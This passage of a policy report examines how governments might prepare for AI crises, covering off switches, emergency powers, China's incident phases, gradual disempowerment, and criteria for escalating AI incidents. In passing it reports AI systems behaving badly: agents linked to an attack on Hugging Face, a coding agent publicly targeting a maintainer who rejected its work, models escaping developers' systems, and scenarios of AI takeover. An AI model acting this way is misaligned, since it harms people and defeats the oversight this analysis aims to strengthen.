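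His recommendation follows from this exception. In the digital simulation, adding steps that needed authorisation reduced a very intelligent system's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. Requiring a human signature would also slow honest work, so companies would probably reserve it for actions that are hard to reverse.

### Preparing a halt in advance

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call on governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. The institute is a non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default. Governments would need to know where the specialised chips are, be able to check how people use them, and have agreed on who can order a halt. They could build all this before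 deciding whether to use it.

This would shorten mobilisation, which may be the slowest stage of the response. If governments decided tomorrow to stop the largest training runs, they might spend years negotiating a treaty and finding the chips. Someone who thinks a halt is unlikely to be needed could still support the preparations, just as a city can reserve land for a flood wall it may never build. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that their plan would be hard to implement and would delay AI's benefits. A government could also misuse the power to halt training, for example by stopping every company except one it favours.

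Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests a more modest version, in which countries draft agreements now and sign them when a crisis creates the political will. Negotiators drafted the ozone treaty's 2016 amendment, which reduces another group of harmful gases, years before governments adopted it. Chatham House also found that crises such as Chernobyl usually speed up existing institutions and rarely create new ones.

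Some AI companies seem to expect such a crisis. In October 2026 NDTV relayed an Axios report that executives were privately discussing how politicians and the public would react to a major AI incident, such as a cyberattack on electricity or water supplies. Several insiders thought one could happen within six to twelve months. Proposals to require a "kill switch" in advanced systems have support from both American parties, but experts doubt that shutting down all AI systems would be practical. Hospitals and banks may depend on them by the time of a shutdown, and copies that anyone can download would keep running. Switching off one company's agents is much easier, and the events of July suggest starting there.

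### Abilities that help in many crises

If nobody can predict which AI crisis will come, a government can ask what capabilities it would need across many different crises. Defence planners call this capability-based planning. Britain's preparations before 2020 show why it might help. Influenza topped the government's list of risks for over a decade, but its plans didn't anticipate a virus that people without symptoms would spread widely.

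Mengesha and colleagues tested the method for Arcadia Impact, an organisation that runs AI governance projects. They wrote scenarios for four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, and the use of AI in seizures of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only the most familiar dangers, they combined features such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether a human approved the action. For each scenario they asked whether a given government ability would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

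The team rated only 13 of the 65 abilities on its list, and judged that governments would have to prepare 12 of those in advance. Getting institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries helped in the widest range of scenarios. But by the team's count, getting institutions to work together would change the course of a crisis in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use.

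Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 abilities at once. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time. A government that prepared only half of the abilities might therefore gain very little in such a crisis.

The team treats these results as illustrations. At most two team members rated each ability, and they assumed a generally competent government, which not every country has. The method can help a government decide what to prepare, but it doesn't set triggers for using those preparations. Even so, naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis would take little effort and save time in almost any of them.

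### Emergency powers and their limits

Governments may need legal powers to act on a trigger. Chatham House recommends contingency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies or temporarily restrict a system, subject to review by courts and the public.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that fear of AI will lead American governors to claim emergency powers before there is an emergency. Many state laws define disasters so broadly that a governor could suspend regulations or seize property because of an AI incident. Cato wants governors to act only on objective findings, for instance by a technical body independent of the company involved. Under its proposal, a declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence,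 and the law would exclude the most sweeping powers.

These limits would still let a governor act within hours, so they would barely slow the initial response. The difficulty is getting independent findings in time. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had connected the attack to its own agents. Legislators working to a 14-day deadline would have had to vote more than three weeks before the report came out. An investigating body with staff and access arranged in advance could give them preliminary findings, and later renewals could depend on the full report.

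Automatic powers would be quicker, but a faulty indicator could shut down a service that hospitals need. As with missile warnings, the case for acting without a human decision is strongest when officials can easily reverse the action. Cutting a suspicious group of AI agents off from the internet for a day would be much easier to reverse than seizing a data centre.

### China's four phases

China's general emergency law divides emergency management into four phases. In the first, officials try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, and in the second they monitor dangers and issue warnings. The third phase covers the response, including rescue work, and the fourth covers recovery and rebuilding. In February 2025 the government added AI security to a list of dangers to monitor that also includes earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases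 to generative AI and define four levels of incident severity.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding if-then commitments to the first two phases. Developers would set thresholds and safeguards during preparedness, then test their models regularly during monitoring. If a dangerous model got past these measures, they would restrict access to it during the response phase and revise their thresholds during recovery. This would connect company tests to a system in which officials already have assigned duties, something American frameworks mostly lack.

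China so far lacks commitments to act before sudden harms from AI. None of the three Chinese companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework had done so. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, but companies don't have to adopt it. China's regulators acted quickly in a smaller case. When an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, they restricted its use in state firms and agencies over data security concerns.

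The World Internet Conference's report, written mainly in Beijing with contributors from several countries, sorts AI risks by how fast they develop and whether people can undo the harm. For frequent harms that spread quickly, it recommends rapid containment. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before release, thresholds set in advance, and a way for people to take over or shut the system down. For effects that build up slowly and leave more time to intervene, it recommends continuous monitoring and early adjustment.

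## Artificial intelligence: harms that build up gradually

Some researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe gradually, with people losing control of their economies and governments over many years through decisions that each seemed reasonable at the time. AI companies' safety tests aren't designed to detect this. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that the tests typically cover weapons, cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control. A gradual loss of control would depend less on what one model can do than on how much work and decision-making people hand over to AI.

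### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes it to collapse.

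Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is widespread, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer know what to believe can't agree on how to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The cyberattack would be useless as a trigger for action to prevent this collapse, because most of the damage that made the collapse possible came earlier.

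Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread, but weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, since connected countries can also help each other. She also considers the objection that accumulated harms are too complex to track, and replies that this is a reason to build better monitoring. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system, but she acknowledges that researchers must still work out which early signals to look for.

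### How people could lose influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without a final shock. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaced people in these roles, people might still vote and choose what to buy, but companies and governments would have less reason to respond to them.

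They make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without human followers.

The loss could be relative or absolute. In the milder case, people stay comfortable, perhaps on a state income, while AI systems make more and more of the important decisions. In the worse case, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

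The table traces one chain of events from this argument, with a rough judgement of the evidence for each step.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI becomes able to do more of the work people are paid for | Strong for well-defined tasks, especially in software; weaker for whole jobs |
| Employers use AI instead of people | Some automation is under way, but its effect on total employment is uncertain |
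| Wages make up a smaller share of national income | Little; the American share stayed near 60% for over a century |
| Governments depend more on taxing AI profits than on taxing workers | None yet, but it would follow if wages shrank and governments taxed the profits |
| Governments pay less attention to citizens | Indirect, from countries that live on oil revenue |
| Citizens can't reverse the change | Speculative |

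To illustrate the fourth step, suppose wages make up 60% of national income, and the government taxes wages at 30% and all other income at 20%. Workers then provide 69% of the revenue from these taxes. If the wage share falls to 20% and the tax rates stay the same, workers provide only 27%.

The comparison with oil states supports the fifth step. Governments that rely on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens, and can use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one despite its large oil revenues, which suggests that strong institutions can survive this change. Norwegians also still work and pay taxes, so their experience doesn't show what would happen if the state hardly needed them.

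For the last step, Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI surveillance and automated security forces could let a government stop protests before they grew. They also think that attempts to fix one part of society could weaken another. If the state supported everyone who had lost their job, for example, citizens would depend on the state as the state came to depend less on them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. An accident or a public backlash could interrupt it before disempowerment is complete. The training pauses of 2026 make such an interruption more plausible, although they responded to dangerous models and agents, not to a slow loss of human influence.

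### When several harms reinforce each other

A third account, *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), also starts from ordinary harms: cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance, weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth. A polycrisis is a set of harms that together do much more damage than they would separately.

The main reason they might do so is that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the others. Bales describes four ways this could happen:

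- unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which makes it harder for governments to function
- constant emergencies use up money, staff and public patience
- rich people can protect themselves, so those with the most power have less reason to act
- disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong.

Suppose three crises each need 40% of an emergency agency's staff. The agency can handle any two at once but not all three, so the third does much more harm than it would alone.

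Bales thinks a polycrisis could end in extreme concentration of power, or in AI systems making most of the decisions that shape society. It could also make a sudden AI takeover easier by weakening society's ability to resist. He calls these routes speculative and claims only that they are plausible enough to investigate. Bales notes that harms can also offset each other, as when a serious accident leads to regulation that prevents other harms. He leaves this aside because he is studying how things could go badly wrong, so his account can't show how likely a polycrisis is.

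### Testing the rules for reporting incidents

If gradual harms are possible, governments need rules that would bring them to someone's attention. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote a set of criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They drew on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance, then applied the criteria to ten cases. The eight criteria are:

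1. Causation: did AI help cause the incident?
2. Scope: do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Immediate escalation: did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model leave its developer's systems without permission, or did the developer lose control?
4. Pattern: does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
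5. Harm: has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Spread: does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

Assessors work through these in order. They escalate cases that need international coordination, issue alerts for those that need shared information or support, and discard the rest. They immediately escalate any incident that meets the third criterion, much as governments must always notify the WHO of certain diseases.

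| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state use Claude to speed up spying on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Thousands of people use Grok to make sexualised images without the subjects' consent | Escalate |
| Researchers get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
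| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role is unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly doesn't alert the authorities to a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds fake news made with AI | Escalate |
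| A pro-Kremlin network of websites plants disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents with a clear cause. They worked less well for the Grok images and the psychological harm, because most individual cases were too minor to escalate. These harms qualified for escalation only because the fourth criterion let the assessors treat many cases as one.

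Even then, the result is less clear than it looks in the table. Both cases scored level 3 for several kinds of harm but level 4 for none, and the scale had no way to combine those scores. The assessors therefore seem to have relied on their own judgement of the whole pattern. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other people might have judged the cases differently. Ten cases are enough to find weaknesses in the rules but not to estimate how often the rules would fail.

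### Four ways the rules miss harms

Many rules apply only after harm is confirmed. But a developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. Gomez and colleagues think officials should act before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result.

AI laws also tend to assess incidents one at a time. At the peak, Grok users made about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might rate only level 2 or 3, but millions together would rate level 4 or 5. Lawmakers could follow the rules for European banks, which already have to assess computer failures together when they share a cause.

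Other thresholds are hard to apply. The EU's AI Act counts a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights as a serious incident, but a developer can't easily tell from its data when one has occurred. California's definition of a catastrophe is clear, but its thresholds for casualties and damage are very high. The EU's rules for banks fall between these two, with measurable thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

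Finally, the rules treat every harm as an event. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing condition" for a harm that continues at a low level across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of a mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause these crises, since some people in any group that large would be ill anyway. But if it did cause some of them, the harm would have no specific date.

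A trigger based on an ongoing condition can stay on permanently. If officials had to hold an emergency meeting whenever AI was harming people in several countries, they would meet every week and soon stop taking the meetings seriously. If the trigger were instead 50 deaths in one incident, they might never meet, even if AI contributed to 1,000 deaths a year, because each death would count as a separate incident.

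### Watching for abnormal changes

Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes in a harm's rate, severity or distribution. Banks do this with fraud. They expect some every month and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance.

AI companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI counts signs of a mental health crisis, and Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential". The two measures overlap, but nobody can add the results together. Companies would then need to measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Regulators could set tolerances only after both steps, because a tolerance is useless if each company defines the harm differently or sets its own baseline.

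Here is an example with invented numbers. A chatbot has 100 million weekly users. In a normal week, 0.05% of them, or 50,000 people, show signs of severe emotional dependence, and the weekly rate has a standard deviation of 0.002 percentage points. The company must report any week in which the rate exceeds 0.056%, three standard deviations above normal. If the variation follows a normal distribution and each week is independent, a false alarm occurs about once every 14 years. An update that raises the rate to 0.065% triggers a report after one week, when 15,000 more people than usual are affected.

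A slow rise is easier to miss. If the rate grows by 2% a month, it rises only about 6% a quarter. A company that reports only quarterly rises of more than 10% would never have to report this one, although the rate would double in under three years. With a fixed baseline of 0.05%, the same rise would reach the 0.056% trigger in about six months.

But with a fixed baseline, regulators would still treat 50,000 affected people as normal, so they also need a limit based on how much harm is acceptable. Suppose they set it at 0.1% and redesigning the chatbot takes a year. If the rate grows 2% a month, it will rise by about 27% in that time, so the redesign has to start by the time the rate reaches about 0.079%.

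The average can also hide a change in who is affected. If a tenth of users are under 18 and their rate triples to 0.15%, a fall in the adult rate to 0.039% would leave the overall figure unchanged. Companies would need to report rates separately for each age group, along with signs of severity such as hospital admissions.

The main obstacle is that private companies hold nearly all the data. They also have little reason to look for figures that might force them to change a popular product, so regulators would probably have to make the reporting compulsory.

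### Acute and chronic risks in Britain

British risk planning treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem that gradually weakens the economy, society or national security. It separates chronic risks from acute ones, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response, such as a terrorist attack or a major flood.

That suits gradual disempowerment better than a sudden loss of control, but calling a risk chronic doesn't set a level at which a minister has to act. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the assessment behind the national risk register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those rated less likely than once in 100,000 years. A harm that takes twenty years to build up could therefore get little attention until its last two years.

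They identify the National Capabilities Assessment, which tests how well the government could respond to emergencies, as Britain's only current way to prepare for acute AI risks. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities. The government has also published scenarios for AI in 2030, but these describe possible futures more than the actions officials would need to take.

Emergency planning may be the wrong tool for some gradual harms. In one of their scenarios about concentrated power, Mengesha and colleagues rated none of the emergency abilities on their list as indispensable. They suggest that either the list was incomplete or the problem didn't call for an emergency response. If the second explanation is right, bodies such as competition authorities and tax departments would be responsible, and they would need their own triggers.

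### What governments could measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of the economy that goes to wages, how many major company decisions AI makes, and AI's role in law and policy. Their list has no agreed triggers. The table pairs three possible indicators with actions they could trigger.

| Indicator | Possible action | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in jobs AI can do, and wages' share of national income | Longer unemployment benefits, retraining, higher taxes on AI profits | Recessions and trade also affect jobs and wages |
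| Share of important decisions left to AI | Require a person to decide, and keep staff trained to work without AI | People may simply approve whatever AI suggests |
| Share of computing power, AI revenue or public contracts held by a few companies | Investigate competition, block mergers, make it easier to change supplier | Market share doesn't measure political influence |

Unemployment benefits show that a trigger can work for the first indicator. American states must extend benefits when the unemployment rate among insured workers reaches 5% and is at least 20% above its average for the same period in the previous two years. The second condition causes the baseline problem described above. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer counted as a rise, so Congress temporarily let states compare it with the previous three years.

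The wage share would be a slower indicator. Suppose it falls by half a percentage point a year but also varies randomly each year with a standard deviation of one point. It would typically take about seven years to be 95% confident that the share was falling at all. Employment among young people entering the jobs most exposed to AI might change sooner, but a weak economy could also cause it to fall.

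Reliance on AI is harder to measure than employment, because an official who signs every recommendation still appears to be in charge. One test is to give officials some AI recommendations containing deliberate mistakes and measure what share of the mistakes they catch. If that share fell below an agreed level, the agency would have to give officials more time per case or stop using AI for those decisions.

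Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more valuable AI becomes, the more companies will want to get around the limits, and a country that imposes them alone may fall behind its rivals. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Triggers could give people time to find such a plan but can't replace it.

### Whether slow adoption leaves enough time

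Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think society will have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that after a better model is built, companies still have to turn it into useful products, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore favour ordinary regulation and resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover, over drastic limits on AI.

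Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that its models did with only broad supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Both sides can cite this rise. People were still more closely involved in the rest, even though Anthropic has experts, money and early access to its own models, so a hospital or tax office will probably take far longer to hand over as much work to AI. But if a government department changed as quickly as Anthropic did, a law that took two years to pass would come too late. However, one AI company's figures are weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

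Data on users are similarly mixed. In a 2026 study, Anthropic's researchers and others examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They found that fewer than 1 in 1,000 carried a severe risk of undermining the user's judgement, but that the share had risen between late 2024 and late 2025.

The argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on speed, so slow adoption doesn't refute it. Slow adoption does make the danger easier to manage, provided people can still change course when they notice a problem. The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that changing course may become harder every year. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in skills they think AI will replace, which makes them more dependent on it. A company that went back to human workers could also lose customers to rivals that kept using AI.

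Suppose a benefits office gives its casework to AI, and a tenth of the remaining experienced staff leave each year without being replaced. To work without AI, the office needs half its original number of experienced staff, and new staff take three years to train. For the first six years, it could switch back within weeks. After that, its response time would jump to as much as three years, even though nothing had visibly gone wrong.

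Dependence on AI isn't always harmful. People can't easily give up electricity either, and few want to. It matters more whether they can still correct an AI system, replace it or do without it for a while if it fails. The benefits office could test this by working without AI for one day each year. If the office failed, its director would have to hire and train staff before giving AI more work.
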